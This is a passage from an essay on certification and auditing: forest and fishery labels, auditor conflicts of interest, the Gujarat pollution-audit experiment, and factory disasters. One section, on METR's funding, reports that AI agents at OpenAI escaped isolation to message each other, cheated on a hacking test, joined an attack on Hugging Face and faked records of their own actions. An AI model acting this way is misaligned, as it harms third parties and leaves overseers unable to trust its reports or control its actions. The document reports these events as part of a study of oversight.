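Certified forests make up only about 10% of the world's forests, so even a substantial improvement inside them might not show in the national figures. The satellite data also count any complete removal of the canopy as loss, including clear-cut logging where the trees will grow back. FSC certifies forests for timber production, so some of the loss the study counts may be logging that the standard allows. The largest recent drop in FSC's certified area came from the suspension of certificates in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine, which had little to do with forest management.

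Taylor and colleagues also found no link between the amount of protected land, such as national parks, and lower forest loss. Yet they cite research that compared protected and unprotected land more directly, and estimated that protection prevented about 30% of forest loss in one case and 72% in another. A method that doesn't detect an effect of that size could also miss an effect of certification. Alternatively, protection may only push clearing into other parts of the same country, in which case the national figures are more reliable.

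Taylor and colleagues would have preferred to compare forests directly, but neither scheme publishes full maps of the areas it has certified. FSC has such maps but doesn't release them, and the locations it does make public are disclosed voluntarily and are incomplete. With the full maps, anyone could use free satellite data to look for clearing inside certified boundaries. Taylor and colleagues don't want to abolish certification, and they accept that it may have prevented greater losses.

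### Large mammals in the Congo Basin

The most favourable evidence for FSC concerns animals. Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, placed camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired each of seven certified concessions with an uncertified one in the same area. They set 28 to 36 cameras in each concession on a one-kilometre grid and collected nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species.

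Cameras in certified concessions recorded mammals 1.5 times as often overall as those in uncertified ones. The rate was 2.7 times as high for animals heavier than 100 kilograms, 2.5 times for those between 30 and 100 kilograms, and 3.5 times for those between 10 and 30, with no difference for animals under 10 kilograms. One would expect this pattern if certification reduced hunting, because hunters prefer larger animals, which also take longer to recover. Signs of hunting also appeared at fewer camera sites in the certified concessions.

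FSC companies in the region close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and hunting equipment, give workers and their families access to other meat, and send out rangers. Most of these are process requirements, so the Congo study suggests that outcome standards aren't the only kind that can work. Unlike a management plan, these measures directly interfere with hunting, the main cause of harm. A hunter who can't drive into the forest or carry meat out on a company truck will probably kill fewer animals, whether or not anyone reads the company's wildlife policy.

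Roadblocks are also easy to audit because the company controls the road, an auditor can inspect the barrier, and the company can't easily excuse a missing one. A deforestation target is harder to audit because farmers may be doing the clearing, and its pace may depend on crop prices or government policy. Hunting was also widespread in the region, so it could fall substantially, while the Mexican forests were losing only about a tenth of a percent of their area each year.

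### How much selection could explain

Zwerts and colleagues call their results strong evidence for FSC, but they have no photographs from before certification. Companies that sought certification may already have had better rangers or more wildlife. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing pairs with similar elevation and similar distances to roads, rivers, settlements and protected areas, but they could not match companies on how much their managers cared about hunting. One certified company also refused to let them in. If conditions in its forest were worse than in the other certified forests, leaving it out makes the certified group look better than it should.

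Animals can also move between concessions. Forest elephants range over several concessions and avoid places where people threaten them. Suppose two neighbouring concessions have 100 elephants each, and 43 elephants move from the uncertified one to the certified one. The certified concession then has 143 elephants and its neighbour has 57. This matches the ratio of 2.5 that the cameras recorded for elephants, but the total is unchanged. A refuge is valuable to elephants, but providing one would be a much smaller achievement than raising their numbers. Movement is a less convincing explanation for species that stay in a small area.

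Cameras record encounters, which depend on how active animals are as well as how many there are. Zwerts and colleagues think activity alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference among the larger animals. Determining how much of the difference FSC caused would require photographs from the same concessions before and after certification. Identifying which measure was responsible would also require experiments that varied the measures separately.

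Results from elsewhere suggest that the Congo findings may not apply to wildlife in general. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino, 2023) reviewed 57 studies from around the world and pooled the 15 that compared certified with uncertified forest in enough detail. Certification had no clear effect on the abundance of plants, birds and mammals taken together. Mammals did better in certified forests, as they did in the Congo Basin, but the benefit appeared among smaller species, where Zwerts and colleagues had found none. Plant variety was also higher in certified forests, though this is based on very few measurements.

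The results also depend on what certified forests are compared with. Among studies that compared them with protected or untouched forests, half found no difference and 40% found that the certified forests were worse. A label that means "better than ordinary logging" can therefore be accurate and still mislead a shopper who thinks it means wildlife is unharmed.

### How a fishery earns the MSC label

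The MSC standard puts more weight on outcomes than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because it asks about the state of the fish stock as well as the way people manage it. The MSC leaves the assessment to independent certifiers, who work roughly as follows:

1. The fishery can ask for a confidential pre-assessment, which tells it whether a full application is likely to succeed.
2. In the full assessment, a team of experts scores the fishery on more than twenty performance indicators. These fall under three principles: the health of the target stock, the effect on the wider ecosystem, and the quality of management.
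3. Each indicator has descriptions of what deserves a score of 60, 80 or 100. A score of 60 is the minimum acceptable, 80 represents good practice and 100 is close to ideal.
4. The fishery fails if any indicator scores below 60, or if its average for any of the three principles is below 80.
5. Where an indicator scores at least 60 but less than 80, the certifier sets a condition. The fishery must raise the score to 80 by a deadline, normally within the five-year life of the certificate.
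6. Other groups can object before the certificate takes effect. Auditors then check progress every year.

Suppose a principle has four equally weighted indicators, and a fishery scores 90 on three of them and 60 on the fourth, which concerns seabirds caught by accident. Its average is 82.5, so it passes that principle. It can use the same blue label as a fishery that scored 90 on everything while it works on the seabird problem.

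Conditions are a sensible way to encourage improvement. A fishery that had to be perfect before it could apply might never try, and one that already sells labelled fish could lose the label if it misses a deadline. But its fish can carry the label for years before it makes the required improvements. During that time the certificate is partly a prediction about what the fishery will do, and few shoppers know this. The conditions appear in public assessment reports, which are long and technical.

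### Whether certified fish stocks are healthy

In 2012, two groups of researchers examined MSC stocks and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. Both used maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch people can take from a stock year after year without running it down.

*Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* (Froese and Proelss, 2012) concluded that 31% of the MSC-certified stocks with adequate data were overfished and still subject to overfishing. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones and found that 74% of the certified stocks and 44% of the uncertified ones were above the size that produces the maximum sustainable yield.

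Much of the argument that followed was about the word "overfished". Froese and Proelss applied it to stocks that had fallen below the size that produces the maximum yield. Agnew and colleagues replied for the MSC's side in 2013 that even a well-managed stock fluctuates around that size, and that fisheries managers normally call a stock overfished only below a much lower limit. Froese and Proelss answered that a stock depleted by fishing is overfished, whatever managers call it.

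A stock between the two thresholds can meet the MSC standard and fail the one Froese and Proelss would prefer. More careful auditing would not resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about where the threshold should be.

They agreed on more than the exchange suggests. Froese and Proelss still advised people to buy certified seafood because they found that healthy, moderately fished stocks were three to four times as common among certified products as among others. That comparison is the relevant one for a shopper choosing between two packets of fish.

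It is much less clear that the MSC made the stocks healthy. Gutiérrez and colleagues, some of whom worked for the MSC, report that certified stocks grew by 46% over ten years and uncertified ones by 9%. But many of the certificates were only a few years old, so some of that growth must have come before certification. They also compared certified fisheries with fisheries that chose not to continue after the confidential pre-assessment. The certified group caught fish at 67% of the rate that would produce the maximum yield, and the group that dropped out at 92%. This is good evidence that certification selects fisheries that fish less intensively, but it doesn't show how much certification improves fish stocks.

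### Objections that rarely succeed

Environmental groups have often thought a certifier scored a fishery too generously. Under the MSC's procedure, they can file a formal objection, which an independent adjudicator decides. In *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (2013), Christian, Ainley and colleagues counted 19 such objections, only one of which had prevented a fishery from being certified.

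Christian and colleagues blame loose wording in the standard, which they say lets certifiers and adjudicators interpret it too generously. They weren't neutral, because Christian worked for an environmental coalition that had itself filed an objection. The count is also ambiguous. Objectors might lose because the certifiers were right, or because an adjudicator can let a score stand even while thinking it too high. The adjudicator broadly decides only whether the certifier made a serious mistake or reached a score that no reasonable certifier could have reached.

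An objection that doesn't block a certificate can still help, for instance by making the certifier explain a score or add a condition. But for objections to catch false passes, an adjudicator must be able to re-examine the evidence and change the score. Otherwise the procedure mainly protects against careless or irrational decisions, and will rarely correct a certifier who is consistently a little too generous.

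### Whether the fish in the packet is the certified fish

A label is worthless if it is on the wrong fish. The MSC requires each company that handles certified seafood to keep it separate and traceable. This system is called chain of custody, and DNA tests offer an independent check on it.

In an early test, *Genetic detection of mislabeled fish from a certified sustainable fishery* (Marko, Nance and Guynn, 2011) examined 36 fish sold as MSC-certified Chilean sea bass in American shops. At the time, the certified supply came from waters around South Georgia in the South Atlantic. Three of the fish were a different species, and five of the other 33 had genetic markers that the researchers did not find in the South Georgia population.

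*DNA barcoding validates species labelling of certified seafood* (Barendse, Roel and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger and more reassuring test, which found the wrong species in fewer than 1% of about 1,400 labelled products from 18 countries. The study came from the MSC's own testing programme. It also checked species, which is an easier test to pass, since a fish can belong to the right species and come from the wrong stock. In the sea bass study, more of the suspicious fish had the wrong origin than the wrong species.

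AI has a similar problem, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A hospital that relies on a certificate needs some way to confirm that it is using the version the auditor examined.

### Suspending the label for mackerel and lobster

Certifiers can suspend a certificate when conditions change. In March 2019 the north-east Atlantic mackerel fisheries lost the right to use the MSC label. The stock had declined, and the countries that fish it were together catching more than scientists advised because they could not agree on how to divide the total. A fleet could keep excellent records and obey its national quota while the fleets together took too many fish.

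The suspension gave buyers accurate information, but it did not end the overfishing. In September 2025, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on catches, recommended a mackerel catch for 2026 about 70% below the level it had advised for 2025. The companies that wanted the label back could lobby their governments, but they couldn't sign an international agreement themselves. They had limited control over the outcome, like a logging company in the Amazon whose forest attracts farmers.

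The certifier suspended the Gulf of Maine lobster fishery's certificate in December 2022, after a federal court ruled that the government's regulation of the fishery broke laws protecting the North Atlantic right whale. Only a few hundred of these endangered whales are left, and the fishery's ropes can entangle them. The standard requires fisheries to comply with the law, so the ruling was enough for a suspension. In 2023 an appeals court sided with the lobster industry in a related case.

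Neither court decision changed how many whales the ropes were entangling. A legal ruling is public and definite, while deaths in a population of a few hundred whales are rare, and it is often impossible to tell whose rope caused them. So the certifier acted on a ruling, which it could verify, even though the ruling was only loosely connected to the harm.

### Why AI standards tend to measure paperwork

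AI certifiers face the same temptation. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a developer has a testing policy, but showing that a model rarely causes harm takes far more work. That work grows as the acceptable rate of harm falls.

Suppose a standard allows a serious error in no more than one patient summary out of 50. An auditor who checks 150 randomly chosen summaries and finds no serious error can be about 95% confident that the model meets the standard. If the limit is one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 summaries without a serious error, and a clinician may have to compare each one with the patient's full record. Those summaries must also resemble the ones the hospital will produce.

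Some harm also depends on people outside the developer's control, like the farmers in the Amazon. A hospital might tell its doctors to read the original record alongside each of a model's summaries, or let them rely on the summary alone. The same model would harm different numbers of patients in each case, so certifying a low rate of harm would also mean certifying how the hospital uses the model.

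A standard for AI will therefore have to include process requirements, and the Congo study suggests which ones to prefer. A useful requirement blocks a known route to harm, is within the developer's control and gives an auditor something to check independently. For instance, the release system could block any new version of the summarising model until it has passed a test on long records that include allergies. An auditor could try to release a version that fails the test and see whether the system stops it. A written commitment to test thoroughly is also within the developer's control, but it doesn't block a route to harm or give an auditor anything to check independently.

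Someone would still have to measure the outcome, at least in a sample of hospitals, because a sensible requirement can achieve less than expected, as the logging rules did in Honduras. To make this possible, certifiers would need to publish which versions they examined and which products use them. Researchers could then compare errors in certified and uncertified systems, before and after certification. They have been unable to do this for forests without the maps.

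Conditional certificates would need much shorter deadlines in AI than in fishing. A fishery that has five years to protect seabirds will probably still be catching the same fish with similar boats five years later. A developer given five years to stop its model from omitting allergies could replace that model several times before the deadline, and every version could carry the certificate.

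## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A good standard achieves little unless the auditor applies it honestly. In most certification schemes, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This arrangement, known as auditee-pays, is normal for audits of factories, forests, fisheries and company accounts, and for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

### How the conflict works

Suppose the developer of the record-summarising model wants a certificate under a standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't say how many tests to run. One certifier would have clinicians compare 3,000 summaries with the patients' records, which at $20 a summary costs $60,000. A rival thinks 150 summaries are enough and asks for $3,000. The developer believes its model is safe, so it sees no reason to spend the extra $57,000.

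A strict certifier that loses a client to a more lenient rival will notice why. The rival has reason to stay lenient too, because if it refuses the certificate this year, the developer can hire someone else next year, and other developers may hear about the refusal. Certifiers therefore compete on leniency as well as price, even if nobody takes a bribe. Over time, the strict ones either cut their tests or leave the market, and the usual fee no longer covers a proper check. An honest auditor who accepts that fee then has to do a less thorough check or lose money.

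Having the audited company pay the auditor has advantages. The company that benefits from the certificate bears the cost, it can choose an auditor who understands its technology, and nobody has to wait for a government budget. A safe developer might even prefer a strict auditor, whose certificate is better evidence, but only if buyers can tell strict auditors from lax ones. A hospital buying the system sees much the same certificate from both.

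### Shopping for a good rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this conflict for the agencies that rate bonds and other investments. In the model, an agency learns something about how risky an investment is and proposes a rating to the company selling it. The seller pays only if it decides to publish the rating. The agency can earn a fee by describing a bad investment as good, but it may lose its reputation, and the profits that depend on that reputation, if the investment fails.

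Roughly, the agency inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the future profits it would lose. Suppose the fee is $100,000 and exposure would cost the agency $1 million. Inflating the rating is profitable if the chance of exposure is 5%, since the expected loss is $50,000, but not if the chance is 20%, which raises the expected loss to $200,000.

The fee is higher when more investors take ratings at face value, because those investors will overpay for a product with an inflated rating. The model therefore predicts more rating inflation in booms, when investors are trusting and failures are rare. In the model, competition between agencies can also make things worse, because a seller who dislikes one agency's rating can buy another's.

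Shopping around makes certificates less reliable even if every certifier is honest. The strict certifier in the earlier example passed 10% of unsafe systems. Suppose the developer of an unsafe system applies to three such certifiers, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only a pass. The chance of getting at least one pass is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With five certifiers it is about 41%. The hospital sees a certificate from a strict certifier and never learns about any refusals.

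### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered polluting plants to have yearly private audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

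The scheme had several safeguards that reformers tend to recommend. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports.

Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

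Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment, covering 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That covered the measurements and left a small profit.
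- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

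The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning their auditors that this might happen.

### What the auditors had been reporting

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, while the back-checks showed that 59% did.

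Out of 100 such plants, the auditors passed 93, although only 41 were within the limit. Even if all 41 passed, at least 52 of the 93 were false passes of the simple kind. So f, the share of bad cases that pass, was at least 52 out of 59, or 88%, about the same as the imaginary lax certifier's 90%. A plant with a pass had at most a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for a plant picked at random, so the particulate readings gave the board very little information.

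The results for all pollutants together were less extreme. Auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, compared with 56% in the back-checks, so they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

An audit and a back-check can differ without dishonesty, because pollution varies from day to day and plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their equipment more cleanly that day. But 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Natural variation wouldn't produce that cluster, and a plant that was only trying to run more cleanly would struggle to land in so narrow a range. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

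One weakness of this comparison is that the researchers didn't choose the back-checked control plants entirely at random. They gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system. The percentages might differ for the whole control group, but this selection seems unlikely to explain a 52-point gap.

### What the new system changed

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. But auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

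Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the change was not simply due to better auditors joining the scheme. Bazerman and colleagues, whom Duflo's team cites, had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. If that was part of the problem in Gujarat, better incentives overcame most of it.

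Higher fees alone probably didn't make the auditors more honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who went from taking no measurements to taking all of them would have spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant, but the average fee rose by only 21,000.

The plants responded by polluting less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at control plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. The average depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

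The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. The improvement therefore depended on a regulator that punished serious offenders once it knew who they were, and accurate audits might have changed nothing if nobody had acted on them.

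More frequent inspections did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the study's funder, describes a second experiment by the same team that roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. In preliminary results, inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

### Which part did the work

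The experiment doesn't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers tested them as one package. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor who expects occasional back-checks may still profit from a reputation for leniency. If the regulator assigns auditors at random but the fee is too low, the auditors will skip measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing the work, or accept a little more money from the plant.

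Two findings suggest that the risk of being caught has an effect of its own. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after a college had recently back-checked one of their clients there. Both findings are weaker than the main results because neither comes from random assignment.

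A 20% sample is enough to make the risk of being caught large. An auditor who invents readings on one visit has an 80% chance of escaping a back-check, but one who does so on ten visits has only a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of escaping every time. Back-checks are also fairly cheap. If each costs as much as the visit it repeats, checking one visit in five adds 20% to the bill, bringing the complete system to about 54,000 rupees per plant. That is more than twice the old price, but the audits bought at that price were largely fabricated.

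### What happened to the reform

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that funded the study, the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. They also needed the High Court's permission, and the new rules only took effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns the auditors, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and that plants pay a fixed amount.

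The back-checks had still not started by 2019. Officials read the audit reports instead of sending someone to take new measurements. No official told 3ie why, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible.

Gujarat adopted two parts of a package whose parts had only been shown to work together, and left out back-checks, which show whether the rest is working. Without back-checks, the board can't pay auditors for accuracy, because it has nothing to compare their readings with. It can still reward them in cruder ways. ATIRA, one of the approved auditors, says the board considers quality and integrity when deciding how many clients each auditor gets.

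In 2022, India's national audit office, the CAG, reviewed the scheme and concluded that the board was not following the High Court's orders prudently. In every case the CAG examined, auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, and the board had not challenged them.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the reform but had still not adopted one by 2019. Neither state had Gujarat's history of court-ordered audits, and companies could have challenged a new requirement in court.

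India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also refer in two places to audits that the company behind a project assigns to the auditor, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The guidelines will determine how much of the old conflict of interest remains.

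### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands often rely on private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor returned to the same factory. Better-trained teams reported more violations.

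The payment result is what one would expect if auditors fear losing clients. The training result suggests that auditors also fail to recognise some violations.

However, the study compares two kinds of audit with each other, not with the truth as the Gujarat back-checks did, so it can't show how accurate either kind is. Suppose a factory has 100 violations, and an auditor paid by the buyer reports 25 while one paid by the supplier reports 20. Their reports differ by only 5 violations, but each auditor has missed at least 75.

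All the audits also came from a single large auditing company. Its staff presumably followed the same procedures whoever was paying, and the data don't cover suppliers that went to a more lenient company instead. Who paid was also not assigned at random, so the audits may overstate the effect of payment if factories that pay for their own audits are better run, or understate it if they are worse run.

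The result for returning auditors gives some support to rotation, perhaps the most popular remedy for overly close relationships between auditors and their clients. But a new auditor who inspects more carefully still needs to win the next contract. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on auditors' tenure had done little to keep them honest.

### Who pays for checks on frontier AI

Some of the best-known outside evaluators of advanced AI models don't charge the developers. One is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR doesn't issue certificates, but it publishes assessments that others rely on, so it faces many of the same pressures as a certifier.

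METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That last rule used to be looser. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, wrote in an earlier post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to some donations from individual employees. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free access to models as an example.

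METR acknowledges that it still uses "significant free tokens" from AI developers. Tokens are small units of text, and developers charge customers for each one their models process.

In the summer of 2026, METR investigated an incident at OpenAI. During a test of hacking skills in July, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, mostly to work out how to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done.

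METR says it took no payment for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack under investigation. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators, though it noticed no specific case of lying.

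Credits are less corrupting than a fee in one respect, because METR couldn't use them to pay salaries and spent them on the investigation itself. But they gave OpenAI influence over how thorough the investigation could be. METR says that without AI assistance a similar study would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. OpenAI also raised the limit on METR's use of the model from 40 to 400 million tokens a minute. A less generous company could have made the investigation much shallower without asking for any changes to the report.

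I would worry less about the credits than about who made the other decisions.

OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates they could examine and agreed the seven questions they would answer, including one it had asked them to add. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR charges no fee, but it writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. Like a paid auditor who fears losing a client, it was conscious that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and it says this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

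METR stands by its conclusions, and the report doesn't read like a favour to OpenAI. It describes agents faking records of their own actions in more than 7% of the transcripts. METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report, and twice invited the investigators back to examine more data. METR also describes the terms frankly, so readers can discount the findings if they want to. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms", and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

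### Other ways to pay

The easiest reforms still have the auditee pay the auditor. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro suggest that a rating agency should collect its fee before it proposes a rating, and that every rating it produces should become public. The fee would then not depend on the result, and a seller couldn't hide ratings it dislikes. Duflo and colleagues note that New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to collect fees upfront in 2008. For AI, a public register could list each application for a certificate and how it ended, including withdrawals. This would do little to reduce certifiers' dependence on repeat business, since a developer could still avoid a certifier that had refused it once.

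A certifier can also separate the staff who judge from the staff who sell. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. But the agency evidently published the less accurate rating even though it had better information, so separation only helps if the independent team has the final word.

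Buyers could pay instead, as clothing brands did for factory inspections under the Bangladesh Accord. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. But it is hard to get buyers to contribute. A $400,000 investigation would cost a thousand hospitals only $400 each, but every hospital would rather let the others pay and read the results for free. Buyers may also not want to learn about problems. A brand that needs its shirts by September may not welcome a report that would force it to change supplier, even if the report comes from its own inspectors.

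Donations avoid this problem because nobody has to sell the results. They can also be large. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can lose interest or have their own opinions about AI, and a donation doesn't give an evaluator the right to enter a company's offices.

Governments can give themselves that right and pay inspectors out of taxes. They then have to compete with AI companies to hire those inspectors, and protect them from pressure from ministers who want the industry to grow. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because it was dissatisfied with public inspection.

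The remaining option is to apply the Gujarat researchers' approach to AI by charging developers a levy, pooling the money, and having a public body assign the auditors and set their fees. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* links METR's credits to SB 813, a bill that would have the state approve private organisations to test frontier models. Any such scheme has to settle who pays those organisations. A levy could cover evaluators' computing costs as well as their salaries, so they would not need free credits.

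Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the experiment's first year. If only three organisations can competently test a frontier model, and one of them has advised its developer, only two can be in the draw. A newly assigned auditor must also spend time learning an unfamiliar system. The public body has to set the fee, although the amount of work may change with every new model. If the fee is too low, it won't cover a thorough audit, as happened with the 24,000-rupee audits in Gujarat.

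Back-checks would need adjusting too. They worked as a deterrent in Gujarat partly because each auditor made many visits. An AI auditor who completes two audits a year, with a one-in-five chance of a back-check on each, has a 64% chance of going the year without one. Rechecking part of every audit would be better. If an auditor has passed the summarising model after examining 150 summaries, a second clinician, chosen without input from the developer or the auditor, could reread a random 30 against the patients' records. At $20 a summary, this would cost $600. The recheck would quickly expose an auditor who had not read the summaries, but not one who had tested the wrong kind of record.

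## What factory inspections missed, and what binding repairs changed

Paying auditors properly does little good if they never see the danger. The visit may be too short, the factory may have prepared for it, or the client may have asked them to check only other things. All of this has happened in social audits, the private checks on working conditions that clothing brands rely on. Two disasters seven months apart made the weaknesses of these audits widely known.

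### The fire at Ali Enterprises

Social Accountability International writes SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, but doesn't inspect factories. Its affiliate SAAS accredits certifiers, which audit factories themselves or hire someone else to do it. According to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012), the Italian certifier RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, on 20 August 2012. On 11 September a fire destroyed the factory and killed more than 250 people.

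According to ECCHR, a human rights group that has supported the victims' families, RINA had left the audit to RI&CA, a subcontractor in Karachi. The German discount chain KiK was the factory's main and perhaps only customer.

In September 2018 ECCHR and a coalition of families, unions and campaigners filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian government. According to the trade publication Just Style (2018), they alleged that the auditors had described several safe emergency routes and enough firefighting equipment, when the factory actually had locked doors, blocked routes, a dead alarm system, an illegally built floor and only one available extinguisher, which did not work. They also alleged that nobody from RINA or RI&CA had ever visited. That last claim is doubtful, because *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that two inspectors went there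 in August.

RINA replied that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken after the fire suggested conditions had changed substantially since then (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018). RINA would not release the audit report, for legal reasons.

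Parts of this defence are hard to believe. Someone could have locked a door after the audit, but a factory is unlikely to have gained an extra floor in two months. Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, recalled finding a locked fire exit in 2010, in 2011 and in July 2012, around the time RINA says it did its audit. Pakistan Today's *Safety Last* (2012) adds that the owners dismissed Shaikh's concerns by saying they were SA8000-certified. They didn't yet have RINA's certificate in July, so either they claimed it early or Shaikh's memory of the conversation is unreliable.

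If RINA is right, a factory stopped meeting the standard within weeks of getting its certificate, and nobody relying on the certificate could have known. A manager can unlock a door for an inspector in seconds and then lock it again. A certificate that lasts for months or years should depend on conditions that are harder to reverse, such as exits that can't lock from the inside. RINA also reports that SAAS later revised the standard significantly, especially on fire safety, so the old requirements may have been inadequate too.

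The complaint went to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* describes a draft settlement under which RINA would have paid $400,000 to people affected by the fire. The complainants signed it in March 2020, but RINA refused. The Italian National Contact Point (2020) then recommended a humanitarian gesture "without any implication in terms of liability", and more careful risk checks in dangerous sectors and countries. RINA (2021) offered scholarships for children at Pakistani schools, rejected any liability and declined to apologise. It had also refused to let the office publish the mediator's report, and people trying to learn from the fire have neither that report nor the original audit.

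Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) report in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* that the factory owners' lawyer cited the certificate while the owners were in jail.

### The collapse of Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed five clothing factories. It collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,130 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories.

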